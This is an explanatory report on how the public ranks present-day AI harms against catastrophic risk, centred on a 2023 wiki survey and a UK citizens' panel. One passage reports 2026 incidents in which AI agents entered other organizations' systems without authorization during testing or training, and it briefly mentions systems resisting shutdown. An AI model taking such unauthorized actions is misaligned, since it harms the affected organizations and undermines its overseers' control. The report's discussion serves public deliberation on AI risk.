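# Putting present-day AI harms and catastrophic AI risk before the public together: what participants ranked first, and what shared themes leave undecided

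## What does it mean to put present AI harms and catastrophic risk on one agenda?

People who study or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) usually sort its dangers into two groups. Present-day harms, such as discrimination, job loss, misinformation and loss of privacy, are those that AI systems already cause or that many people believe they cause. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm, such as mass deaths or the collapse of institutions. Studies define "very large" differently, so a probability of catastrophe means little without its threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at, for example, more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion US dollars in losses, or civilization-scale damage to something intangible such as democratic norms. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that involves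 human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A financial crash could be catastrophic by Saeri and colleagues' threshold without killing anybody.

Loss of control means AI systems acting outside human direction in ways that people cannot readily correct or stop. Published definitions vary in strictness. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, one of several sources whose definitions are collected in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses a stricter definition, in which the systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it. Neither definition specifies how much damage must result. Even an irreversible loss of control over some systems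 need not be catastrophic, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024).

Putting present-day harms and catastrophic risk on one agenda means having the same people consider both in one exercise and come to some view on each. Scientific assessments already do something similar. According to UN News (2026), the preliminary report of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI covers economic effects, security, human rights and child safety in one document. The practical reason for trying this with the public is that legislatures have limited time and regulators have limited money, so somebody has to decide what comes first. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, reads the polls as showing that most people want policy action on AI but few agree on what to prioritize.

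### How the two came apart

The split predates today's chatbots. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found researchers complaining as early as 2016 that worry about superhuman AI distracted from real problems, while some on the other side held that the long-term problems were far greater than any nearer ones. Andrew Ng, a well-known machine-learning researcher, had compared concern about advanced AI to concern about overpopulation on Mars.

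The quarrel became public on May 30, 2023, when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement asking the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field. The preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explained that the statement was brief because people were discussing many urgent AI risks but found it hard to voice concern about the most severe ones.

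Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, arguing that other AI risks are as important and much more urgent. If the signatories think that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they argued, the companies among them should shut down their data centres at once. If the signatories think, as the three writers supposed, that runaway AI still needs a scientific advance nobody can anticipate, then harms already under way deserve more weight because people can reduce them now. The three writers also argued that the executives asking for rules against future rogue systems were the people best placed to gain power from such rules.

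Read side by side, the two texts are closer than the quarrel suggests. The Center for AI Safety called it crucial to address harms that people already feel. Lazar and colleagues wanted possible extreme risks to be part of the conversation and objected to letting them dominate it. Their disagreement is mostly about precedence. (Whether hearing about catastrophe actually lowers concern about present harms is a factual matter, which survey experiments have since tested.)

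The British government defined the scope of its 2023 AI Safety Summit by type of technology. Its discussion paper for the meeting, *Frontier AI*, covered highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, and left out powerful narrow systems. This rule sorts harms by the kind of system that causes them, rather than by when they occur or how large they are.

### Four differences under one pair of labels

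Researchers often call the two groups "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone found that these labels combine four separate differences, each a matter of degree. The first is capability, meaning whether the systems in question exist today or would have to be much more advanced. The second is when the impact occurs. The third is certainty, since some effects are well understood and others are speculative. The fourth is extremity, since some researchers care about impacts of every size and others mainly about very large ones.

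The labels work tolerably well as long as the four dimensions vary together. Biased output from a current system is a present effect of present technology, fairly well documented and limited in scale for each person it affects. Extinction caused by a superhuman system is at the opposite end of all four dimensions. But many cases fall in between. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that today's algorithms perpetuate could have lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality. That would be a long-term impact of near-term technology, and a researcher who sorts by the usual labels may never look for it.

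The labels also lead people to misread one another. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument never depended on their arriving soon. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's account, Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about how important and how tractable the problem is today. Other disputes rest on values that forecasts cannot settle, such as whether people alive now have a stronger claim than future people, or whether the worst off should come first.

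The same analysis applies to "present-day harms" and "catastrophic risk". The first term describes when a problem occurs and the second how large it is, so a problem can fit both, and unemployment is the obvious candidate. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave five risks, including inequality and unemployment, a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, even if governments and companies took pragmatic measures against them. This is a summary of expert belief, not a measured frequency, and the threshold for catastrophe counts money as well as lives. Still, asking the public to choose between "jobs now" and "catastrophe later" would misdescribe what some experts fear about jobs.

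### A line that has moved

In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* still described loss of control as a set of "hypothetical future scenarios". In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long series of actions on computers with little supervision) reached real outside systems without authorization during testing or training. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's models had entered the systems of three organizations, which the company learned from a later review of the records. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to both a failure of operational security and faults in the models' behaviour. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and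 the road ahead* (2026) called this a "warning shot" and described dangerous actions "that no human directed". For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risk, spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises investigating the incident.

Whether these were loss-of-control events depends on the definition. For a time the companies could not reliably direct their models, which fits the European wording. They then stopped the activity, so the events did not meet the stricter test of having no clear path back. Stuart Russell already speaks of "significant loss of control events", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more cautious, and treats recent experiments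 as evidence about component capabilities rather than proof that current systems can cause full loss of control. On either reading, events of this kind have now happened and had real victims. Nothing in 2026 came near a million deaths, but an organizer who lists loss of control under "future" and discrimination under "present" is using an outdated division.

### Four designs

The simplest way to join the two kinds of risk is to have participants rank everything on one list. In a wiki survey, for example, people see two statements at a time, choose one, and can add statements for others to judge. About 1,000 Americans have compared AI risks this way. This method makes everyone compare the risks, but the results depend on how the items are worded and divided. "AI takes jobs" and "AI ends humanity" are different kinds of statement, and five entries about privacy may split the support that a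 single entry would have received.

An organizer can also present the subjects to the same group one at a time. A small citizens' panel did something close to this when it followed the 2023 AI Safety Summit and the fringe events around it. Participants are then left to connect the subjects themselves, in their own thinking and in discussion. Much depends on who speaks, for how long and in what order, and the group may never weigh one subject against the other.

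The third design is a common severity scale. Saeri and colleagues had their 272 experts rate 24 risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), with each level defined for several kinds of harm, including physical, financial and institutional. They used a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. A scale like this makes discrimination and bioweapons comparable only because its designers have already decided which harms are equally severe. Saeri and colleagues concede that this is difficult. They placed "authoritarian lock-in" on the same level as a million deaths, but say it might belong nearer to a hundred million.

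Finally, a shared theme can cover both kinds of risk. Lazar and colleagues offered one when they traced the greatest dangers of technology to the people who use it to gather power and wealth, a complaint that applies equally to today's companies and future systems. Accountability is another, and one can interpret a Stanford deliberation of October 2025 as being about it. Themes make agreement easier. Two people can both want AI companies to answer for the damage they do when one is thinking of wrongly refused loans and the other of an escaped agent, and neither has said which problem the regulator should inspect for first.

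### What a "ranking" can measure

Reports on public opinion often say that people "rank" or "prioritize" AI risks, but these words can refer to at least four measurements: how worried people are, how bad they think the harm would be, how soon they think somebody should act, and how much money and effort they think the problem should get. The same person can rank the risks differently on each measure without contradicting herself. A parent may worry most about a chatbot that her son uses every evening, think an engineered pandemic would be far worse, want new rules on deepfakes before the next election, and prefer to spend public money on retraining workers.

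Severity can mean more than one thing. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers the same average severity rating, 3.49 out of 5. Their estimated chance of a catastrophic outcome was higher for dangerous capabilities (21.5%, 95% interval 16.9 to 26.4) than for competition (16.6%, 12.0 to 21.6), but the intervals overlap, so the difference is uncertain. The experts rated their overall concern as a separate item.

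The whole case against the extinction statement in the 2023 reply rests on the distinction between urgency and severity. How to allocate money is a further question. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international risk management standard that advises organizations to weight each impact by its likelihood and allocate effort in proportion to the expected harm. If one risk is certain to cost $2 billion and another has a 1% chance of costing $1 trillion, the expected losses are $2 billion and $10 billion, so the unlikely risk gets five times the effort. Many people would object that the next million dollars should go where it prevents the most damage, which could be the risk with the smaller expected loss if nobody knows how to reduce the other. A survey that asks only which risk is worse therefore cannot settle the budget.

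### Surveys, deliberations and mini-publics

A survey records what people already think about a question. Each person answers alone, usually within minutes, and a large, well-drawn sample lets the organizers estimate what the whole population would say. In a deliberation, participants first learn about the subject, question experts and hear one another's reasons. The result is what these particular people concluded under those conditions, and it can differ a good deal from what their neighbours believe, as organizers intend.

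Most deliberations of this kind use a mini-public, a small group of residents chosen to resemble the population, who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Citizens' assemblies, juries and panels are all examples. Organizers choose members by lottery, known as sortition, usually with quotas for traits such as age and sex. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* describes a two-stage lottery in which organizers invite people picked at random, often 10,000 to 30,000, and then select among those who respond. In a review of such processes for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Chwalisz counted 289 cases that combined random selection with demographic balancing. The OECD describes four phases. Members learn about the issue, deliberate with the help of facilitators and draft recommendations in their own words, and then the public authority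 answers each recommendation with reasons.

Quotas correct only for the traits that organizers choose. People who accept an invitation to spend days discussing AI are probably more interested in it, or have more free time, than people who ignore the invitation, and matching the group on age and region does not remove this difference. Small groups are also limited because each person counts for so much. In a group of twelve, one person is more than 8% of the total, so a seven-to-five split is almost no evidence of what the country thinks.

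A low survey ranking is also easier to interpret than a missing recommendation from a mini-public. An item ranks at the bottom of a survey because people compared it with others and preferred the others. When a mini-public makes no recommendation on a subject, its members may have thought the subject unimportant, but they may also have run out of time, failed to agree, heard no evidence on it, or thought something they had already written covered it.

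## What did 1,000 Americans put first when they compared AI risks in pairs?

The wiki survey of about 1,000 Americans ran for two weeks in June 2023. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that tries to bring the public into decisions about new technology, published the results that October in *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*. Participants all voted on the same list of statements, which covered misinformation, discrimination and job loss as well as AI systems "taking over". Statements about how to govern AI did better on average than statements about any particular danger. Among the dangers, misuse came first and takeover third, ahead of discrimination and of social and economic effects.

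OpenAI took part as a "committed audience", meaning it agreed to join a discussion with some of the participants and to consider and respond to the findings, but did not commit to acting on them.

### Who voted, and on what

The organizers wanted results that an AI company could use, so they built the exercise around evaluations, meaning tests of what a model does or of how it affects people. A company can test its model for both manipulation and bias without anyone having to decide which is worse. The project's directors, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, gave this as one reason for starting with evaluations in OpenAI's *The Importance of Public Input in Designing AI Systems* (2023), a recorded conversation from that July. Huang also hoped for a prioritized list that would direct resources to concerns in order of importance. Setting priorities requires a correctly ordered list, which is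 much harder to achieve than the complete list that testing requires.

The sample of 1,000 matched the census on age, gender, income and region. Half were women, 37.3% lived in the South and 16.8% had incomes below $25,000. The organizers told recruits that the results would inform decisions at leading AI labs, and that the researchers running the process wanted AI to reflect the public's values. OpenAI separately sent the poll to some ChatGPT users, but the report attributes its results to the representative sample and gives no separate figures for those users.

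The prompt was about "making AI safe for the public", and participants had to complete the sentence "I want to make sure ...". The organizers wrote 92 "seed" statements so that the first voters had something to compare. Some named a kind of harm, some dealt with who uses AI or is affected by it, and others dealt with who should measure and reduce risks, how often, and whether the public should see the results. One seed read "The language model does not pretend to be human". Participants could then add their own statements, and 44 passed moderation, bringing the total to 136.

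The organizers had set the moderation rules in advance. They removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or impossible for them to act on, and rewrote some that were grammatically confusing. They removed a statement that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL" because they could not act on it.

### From votes to a priority score

*Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012) describes the method and All Our Ideas, the website the organizers used. Voters can compare as many pairs of statements as they like, and can say when they can't decide between two. The software favours pairs with few votes so that statements added late can catch up in votes. Because the software chooses the pairs, voters who want to promote a favourite may wait a long time to see it. Choosing between statements also prevents voters from calling every risk a top priority, as people often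 do when asked about one risk at a time.

A statement's priority score estimates the chance, in percent, that it would beat a randomly chosen rival in the eyes of a randomly chosen voter. Salganik and Levy's formula for the website is

score = 100 × (wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2).

The added numbers keep early votes from swinging the score too far. Each statement starts at 50, and winning its first contest raises it to 67 instead of 100.

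An invented example shows how the scores behave. Ana, Ben and Chloe each compare four statements in every possible pair:

- "Companies follow sensible rules"
- "AI does not discriminate"
- "Scammers cannot use AI"
- "AI stays under human control"

Ana cares most about discrimination, then rules, then scams, then control. Ben's order is scams, rules, control, discrimination. Chloe's is control, rules, discrimination, scams. The statement about rules wins two of its three contests with each voter, which gives it six wins, three losses and a score of 64. The other three statements each have four wins, five losses and a score of 45. The statement about rules scores clearly highest, although no voter put it first.

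Every vote gives one statement a win and another a loss, so the scores cluster around 50 whatever the subject. If all 136 statements had described disasters, some would still have scored in the thirties. A low score therefore means that voters usually preferred the other statement in the pair, but it doesn't measure how many people were worried.

Salganik and Levy list two weaknesses of the simple formula. Somebody who votes 100 times has 100 times the influence of somebody who votes once, and a win over a popular statement counts no more than a win over an unpopular one. They built a slower statistical model that corrects for both. In two earlier wiki surveys, one by New York City and one by the OECD, the simple and corrected scores correlated at about 0.95, so these weaknesses are probably not the main concern here.

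### The statements at the top and the bottom

The five highest and five lowest statements were as follows, with most of the wording abridged.

| Statement | Priority score |
|---|---|
| People fully understand what AI models are and how they work; overreliance on what they don't understand is "a huge concern" | 67 |
| There are enough regulations to make AI a positive for society | 66 |
| There are controls for fact-checking, for detecting hate speech and planned violence, and for refusing harmful questions | 64 |
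| AI helps people and does not hurt them | 64 |
| Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and those with access to its development are open about what each part does | 63 |
| People do not get too attached to chatbots as romantic partners or friends | 37 |
| The language model "does just repeat" what its user will agree with | 37 |
| "AI models are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons" | 35 |
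| AI models should be free to speak as they wish, as people are | 33 |
| Get rid of regulations and let AI "run wild" | 20 |

The report gives these scores without vote counts or margins of error, so the uncertainty can only be estimated roughly. In New York's wiki survey, 1,436 people cast 31,893 votes, or about 22 each. At that rate, 1,000 Americans would have cast about 22,000 votes, and each of the 136 statements would have appeared in about 325 pairs. Chance alone could then shift a score in the sixties by about five points in either direction. The top five statements are within four points of one another, so they are effectively tied. The gap between 66 for sufficient regulation and 20 for letting AI run wild is far too large to be due to chance.

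Participants wrote all five of the top statements, although they supplied only 44 of the 136. If authorship made no difference to ranking, this would happen about three times in a thousand. Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), an account by the organization behind the platform, interprets this as a sign that the public expanded the agenda instead of just approving one written by experts. That may be right, but the same pattern appeared in New York and at the OECD, where respondents wrote eight and seven of the top ten ideas, respectively. Salganik and Levy attributed those results to volume and variance. Respondents contributed many more ideas than officials did, and their ideas varied more in quality, so the best ones reached the top even though respondents' ideas were worse on average. Variance could also explain the 2023 result, but volume cannot, because seed statements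 outnumbered participants' statements by two to one.

Salganik and Levy also found that popular contributions either bring information the organizers lacked or put a familiar idea in language that people like better. "Used to help (not hurt) people" is the second kind. It seems to cover almost any AI risk, and it is hard to think of an evaluation that would test it.

Small changes in wording affected the rankings a good deal. A statement about AI being "used to spread misinformation" ranked 8th of the 136, and one about AI being "used for disinformation" ranked 35th. Specialists use "disinformation" for the deliberate kind, but it would be surprising if many voters cared so much more about the accidental kind. One test Salganik and Levy propose for wiki surveys is whether similar statements get similar responses, and this pair does poorly on it.

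### The order of the categories

After the vote the organizers sorted the statements into 15 categories and averaged the scores within each. They classed four of the categories as being about how to deal with risks and the other 11 as types of risk. From the highest average to the lowest, the order was:

| Place | Category | What it covers | Statements | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oversight | Human control and monitoring of AI systems | 5 | How to deal with risks |
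| 2 | Understanding | Public knowledge of AI; reasons behind its outputs | 5 | How to deal with risks |
| 3 | Governance | Regulation, transparency, company accountability | 32 | How to deal with risks |
| 4 | Misuse | Scams, hacking, surveillance, weapons, disinformation | 19 | Type of risk |
| 5 | Performance and truthfulness | Accuracy and reliability | 12 | Type of risk |
| 6 | Advanced AI | Systems "taking over" or developing survival instincts | 10 | Type of risk |
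| 7 | Ecosystem | Monopoly, arms races, open-source models | 6 | Type of risk |
| 8 | Diversity and inclusion | Unequal treatment of different groups | 14 | Type of risk |
| 9 | Social and economic | Jobs, inequality, democracy, environment | 21 | Type of risk |
| 10 | Legality | Copyright, misleading sales claims, obeying the law | 5 | Type of risk |
| 11 | Ethics and behaviour | Privacy, child safety, toxicity, persuasion | 18 | Type of risk |
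| 12 | Cognitive impact | Critical thinking, literacy, creativity | 3 | Type of risk |
| 13 | Wellbeing | Mental and social health | 4 | Type of risk |
| 14 | Accessibility and who's impacted | Unequal access and effects | 9 | Type of risk |
| 15 | Non-interference | Harm done by heavy-handed governance | 3 | How to deal with risks |

The statement counts for the categories add up to 166, 30 more than the 136 statements in the voting pool. The report does not explain the difference, but most likely the organizers put some statements in more than one category. They would have had reason to do this with the top statement, which is about both understanding and overreliance. A statement in two categories affects both averages, so the rankings of the 15 categories are less independent than they look.

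The category averages must also lie close together. Apart from "run wild", every statement scored between 33 and 67. If that one statement affected only the bottom category, the other fourteen averages all fall within those 34 points, so neighbours are less than three points apart on average. A single statement can shift a category's average by about that much. If nine statements average 55 and somebody adds a tenth that scores 35, the average falls to 53. The effect is larger in a category of three, such as cognitive impact, where adding a statement that scores 35 to two that average 55 would lower the average to 48. One clumsy seed statement from an organizer, or one odd opinion from a participant, can therefore lower a small category by several places even if nobody has changed their mind about the risk.

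### Is governance really a higher priority than any risk?

The organizers concluded that people care more about good governance than about specific risks. This is correct as a description of the category averages, and the size of the governance category strengthens the conclusion. If the software paired statements at random, nearly a quarter of a governance statement's opponents would have been other governance statements. Contests within a category always average 50, so the 32 governance statements must have done somewhat better against statements from other categories than their overall average suggests.

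The individual statements separate the categories less clearly. The organizers cite the third-, fourth- and fifth-ranked statements as examples of concern about misuse, and nearly all the governance statements scored lower. Judging each category by its most popular statements would put misuse about level with governance.

A deeper difficulty is that the comparison sets a remedy, governance, against a problem, misuse. Company accountability, for instance, counts as governance in this scheme whichever harm the company has to answer for. A voter who sees "sufficient regulations" next to a statement about one danger may choose regulation because she is thinking of another danger that it would also reduce. Ana, Ben and Chloe did this, producing a clear win for regulation even though they disagreed completely about which danger came first. A country full of such people would show the same preference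 for governance, and a regulator who read the result would not know which danger to address first.

The prompt's opening words, "I want to make sure", also favor governance, because a statement about adequate rules or human oversight is a direct assurance. The single list mixes dangers with remedies, so we cannot tell whether people agreed on both or only on the remedies. Two separate lists would have shown this.

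### How far up was takeover?

"Advanced AI" came sixth overall and third among the 11 types of risk, two places above diversity and inclusion and three above social and economic effects. This is some evidence that ordinary people, not only specialists, worry about AI takeover as well as more immediate risks. At the least, voters did not dismiss statements about advanced AI when they appeared beside more familiar ones.

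But the categories mix present-day harms with catastrophic risks, so the result does not show that people ranked catastrophic risk above present-day harms. The misuse category contains both scams and biological weapons. Arms races are under "ecosystem". "Oversight", which came first, includes how much people can control AI systems, which many researchers would file under loss of control. Moving a few statements between "oversight" and "advanced AI" could have changed the position of both. Job loss shares a category of 21 statements with economic growth, the environment and democracy, so several unpopular statements on other topics could have hidden a popular one about jobs.

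Even "advanced AI" covers more than extinction. A system with a survival instinct might resist being switched off but do little other damage. Voters only chose which of two assurances they would rather have. They did not estimate how likely a takeover was or how many people it would harm, which is roughly what Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to do.

The word "safe" in the prompt may also have lowered the ranking of economic effects. Losing a job to a machine is serious, but not everyone would call it a safety problem. Someone who cared a great deal about wages could reasonably pick a statement about violence when asked about safety.

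The ranking may also be out of date. Voting took place within weeks of the extinction statement of May 30, 2023, when ChatGPT was about half a year old and an AI agent breaking into another company's systems on its own was still hypothetical. Since then, Americans have had three more years with chatbots and have read about the incidents of 2026. A repeat of the survey might rank takeover or jobs higher, but we can't predict which from the 2023 results.

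The organizers made rather little of the result themselves. None of their four main findings concerns advanced AI, and neither do any of their six recommendations. Those ask companies to:

- monitor the effects of AI after its release
- create evaluations for overreliance
- show that they enforce their rules on acceptable use
- share data about how people use their systems
- help people understand AI
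- set up forums for public input

An appendix does suggest evaluations of power-seeking and "existentially risky behavior" as a possible response to the category.

### What voters rejected

The organizers say people "categorically reject" a Wild West for AI. The evidence is that "run wild" came last by 13 points and sufficient regulation came second. This is the firmest result of the exercise, but it depends partly on how the statement against regulation was worded. "Get rid of regulations" is about as extreme as such a statement can be. A milder one, such as that new rules should not burden small companies, might have done much better.

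At the other extreme, the moderators had removed the statement against developing AI at all, so it received no score. Their reason was understandable, since the exercise was supposed to produce evaluations and a wish that AI did not exist doesn't lead to one. But as a result, the survey can show that participants disliked the idea of abolishing regulation, but not what they thought of abolishing AI.

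The closest remaining statement was that AI models "are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons", which scored 35. The statement makes two claims, and a voter could accept the danger but reject the proposed regulation, as specialists were doing at the time, so the score doesn't establish that people were not very worried. In the same month as the vote, Afina and Lewis (2023) argued in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* that the comparison with nuclear weapons was distorting the conversation about regulation. The statement also fits the prompt badly, because the two together literally mean that the voter wants to make sure AI models are dangerous.

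The statement about flattery, which scored 37, may contain a similar error. As printed, it expresses a wish that the model "does just repeat" what its user will agree with, apparently missing the word "not". If voters saw it in that form, many of those who voted against it were voting against flattery, and its low score means the opposite of what it first appears to mean.

### Overreliance and the roundtable

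The organizers' third main finding was overreliance on AI, and it depends heavily on the top statement, which has two parts. The first is that people should understand what AI models are and how they work, and the second is that overreliance on things they do not understand is a huge concern. Participants could have voted for the statement because of either part. The category that covers effects on people's thinking ranked twelfth of 15, which does not suggest that fear of mental decline drove the result, but the category had only three statements, so its rank does not rule that out either.

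Most of what the organizers learned about overreliance came from follow-up conversations with six participants, since everyone else in the sample had only voted. When asked if they would like to join a discussion with OpenAI, more than 300 participants were willing to take part in follow-up conversations, according to *Alignment Assemblies*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of its first nine months. The organizers contacted the first few people who responded, talked with them for 15 to 30 minutes to check that they were serious and available, and chose six, who also gave feedback on the draft recommendations.

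In discussion, participants gave reasons that scores cannot capture. One woman who used ChatGPT every day compared it to satellite navigation, which she said had left people unable to remember routes, and feared that AI would leave them unable to think for themselves. "And I see myself falling into that same trap", she added. Another participant expected AI to become better than people at every decision, so that governments and others would rely on it and people would no longer control their own lives. The participant said this might be an improvement, but found it very frightening.

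This worry does not fit into any one of the usual groups. It begins with a habit people already have and ends with a society that no longer governs itself, even if no AI system disobeys anyone. In the survey, it could have counted as a concern about oversight, cognitive impact or advanced AI. At least one of the six volunteers, given time to talk, did not separate the present problem from the distant one, but six people are too few to show how common the worry was among the other 994.

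A third participant was surprised to learn that chatbots at the time did not generally learn from their conversations with users, so he could not teach one a trait by talking to it. He wished someone had made such information easy to find. The organizers addressed this in their recommendation on public understanding. His surprise also suggests that many voters may have known little about the systems whose risks they were comparing.

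### What OpenAI did with the result

Before the results came out, Andresen (2023) wrote in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, on OpenAI's forum, that the ranked list would inform model evaluations and release criteria. Lama Ahmad, the OpenAI researcher who took part in the July conversation with the project's directors, had been more cautious. She said that building public input directly into model training could have unintended consequences for many people, so the company wanted to act slowly. She also saw a drawback to acting slowly, since people judge such a process partly by whether anything happens afterwards.

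OpenAI's published response in October was closer to Ahmad's caution. The company agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and a clearer account, and said it had already discussed the risk in the documentation for GPT-4, its leading model at the time. It listed existing work on AI literacy, outside testing and grants for experiments in public input, and made a general commitment to research and partnerships in line with the recommendations. The response contains no new evaluation, deadline or release criterion and does not mention the order of the categories. The Collective Intelligence Project acknowledged in its own review that most public input processes, including those it had run, were advisory and created little accountability.

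In a later exercise, *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. It compared their answers with its document describing the models' intended behaviour, and revised the document on some points where the two disagreed. Participants were judging a chatbot's conduct, which is a different task from deciding which of its dangers to deal with first.

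## What did a citizens' panel recommend after following the 2023 AI Safety Summit and its fringe?

The People's Panel on AI was a mini-public of 11 people from across England that met in London from October 31 to November 3, 2023, the week of the British government's AI Safety Summit. Its seven recommendations include a global governing body for AI, a larger role for citizens in decisions, and help for people whose work changes. None mentions extinction or loss of control. But when members reviewed the week on the last morning, they said they had wanted to hear more about both current harms and AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction. The lack of a recommendation on catastrophic risk is therefore weak evidence that they thought it unimportant.

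Jeni Tennison and Tim Davies lead Connected by Data, the advocacy group that organized the panel. In *Let's give people power over AI*, they list the panel's tasks: summarize what members had learned, compare it with their hopes and expectations, imagine how people might take part in future decisions about AI, and make recommendations. The tasks did not include ranking risks, which the Americans in the wiki survey had done that June.

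### One group, two meetings

According to *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government chose to focus its summit on two kinds of risk: misuse, such as using AI to help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. The organizers of the AI Fringe, a separate series of public events in the same week, wanted a broader discussion with more kinds of people in it. Connected by Data (2024) later wrote that the Fringe began with the aim of discussing AI's current effects on society, "rather than purely existential harms". Computer Weekly reports that the panel was also partly a response to the summit's "narrow sectoral focus".

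One group would follow both meetings and judge how well each dealt with the risks and opportunities its members cared about. Such a group can criticize both agendas, which is hard to do in a survey with a fixed list, but its views also depend on what the two meetings offer. The members attended the Fringe in person but followed the summit through recordings and its published declaration, because its roundtables were closed.

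Connected by Data had six weeks to set up the panel. Davies (2023) describes the recruitment in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1*. The Sortition Foundation, which runs lotteries to select such panels, sent information to people on an opt-in list. More than 490 expressed interest, and the foundation drew a stratified random sample of 12. Half were women, their ages ranged from 22 to 70, and their ethnic backgrounds broadly matched the UK population. The foundation also balanced the group by familiarity with AI, from complete newcomers to people confident they could explain it. Davies counted 12 members at the first online meeting but thanked only 11 by name at the end of the week, and Tennison and Davies also give the number as 11.

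The lottery drew only on people who had joined a list and then offered to spend most of a week in London at short notice, not on people invited at random. The group was still varied, and included retired engineers, carers, civil servants and tearoom owners.

### The four days

The first meeting, on October 25, was a two-hour video call. When the organizers asked which AI issues were already on their minds, members raised health care (mostly with hope), social media, the manipulation of information, reliance on AI, employment, and whether AI could get into the wrong hands. Each member also gave one word for how they felt about AI that evening, including "curious", "practical", "nervous" and "frightened".

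On Tuesday, October 31, the panel started with AI that members already lived with, such as smart speakers, facial recognition and food delivery apps. At their first Fringe session, at the British Library, they then heard Nick Clegg of Meta, Madhumita Murgia of the *Financial Times*, and a panel discussion on the need for a conversation about AI safety, whose speakers included the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt and the MP Chloe Smith. Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation, which helped fund the People's Panel, supported an hour of reflection afterwards. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2* (Davies, 2023) reports that members hoped AI companies would respect the privacy of personal data and worried that the data fed into models would perpetuate inequality. Davies also thought that deciding on rules for familiar products could guide the regulation of frontier systems.

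On Wednesday, members tried generative AI tools. ChatGPT told them that, as of its last update in January 2022, the prime minister was Boris Johnson, and several were surprised that it had no live information about the world. They then talked one to one with scientists at a "Hopes and Fears Lab", some of whom worked on AI in health, education or employment and others on truth, fairness and everyday life. At a Fringe session on public voice, panel members asked whether the discussion should start from "what is good for society" instead of from technology. That evening they wrote alternative starting questions, including "How do we want to work?" and "Do we need school and education?" (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3*).

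Thursday began with Fringe sessions on the future of work. The panel then watched recordings of working groups reporting their conclusions on the summit's first day. In the afternoon, panel members and four specialists discussed what government, industry, academia and civil society should each do. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) lists the specialists as Katie Arthur of the government's technology department, Martin Tisné of the philanthropic organization Luminate, Jack Stilgoe of the research programme Responsible AI UK, and Abigail Gilbert of the Institute for the Future of Work. After one more Fringe panel, on protecting democratic institutions, members wrote "postcards from the future" describing 2028 if AI went well. They imagined better cancer research, individual tuition, higher crop yields and a life with fewer screens.

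On Friday morning the members deliberated, reviewed the two meetings and drafted their recommendations. They presented the results at 1:30 that afternoon to an audience in the room and online.

### How much did they hear about loss of control?

The panel probably heard little about loss of control. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit Day 1 and 2 Programme* lists roundtables on loss of control, misuse and unpredictable leaps in capability. The chairs reported back by livestream at the end of the day, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Day one* coverage, and the panel watched recordings of these reports on Thursday. Loss of control may also have come up on Tuesday, in the session on why people were talking about AI safety. The other sessions that Davies and Connected by Data describe were about work, creative industries, democracy and public participation. Judging by their subjects,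 none of the specialists who met the panel was there to explain how a system might escape human direction or how likely that was. Members had no chance to question the chair of the loss-of-control roundtable, though they could question a scientist about medical AI in person.

The summit's attendees saw demonstrations by the government's Frontier AI Taskforce and had a discussion paper on frontier risks. According to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament, they found misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly pressing". The panel, by contrast, spent much of its week on work, public voice and everyday uses, and wrote mainly about those. Each group's conclusions resemble its programme. This does not make either set of conclusions wrong, but we can learn little from comparing them about whether the public and the specialists would disagree if they had heard the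 same evidence.

Tennison and Davies write that fear was the panel's predominant emotion at the start of the week, and that members grew more hopeful as they learned the limits of current systems. Trying a chatbot that didn't know who the prime minister was could have made them less afraid of advanced AI, but for a poor reason. The case for worrying about loss of control rested mainly on systems more capable than the ones members tried, so the limits of a 2023 chatbot were weak evidence against it.

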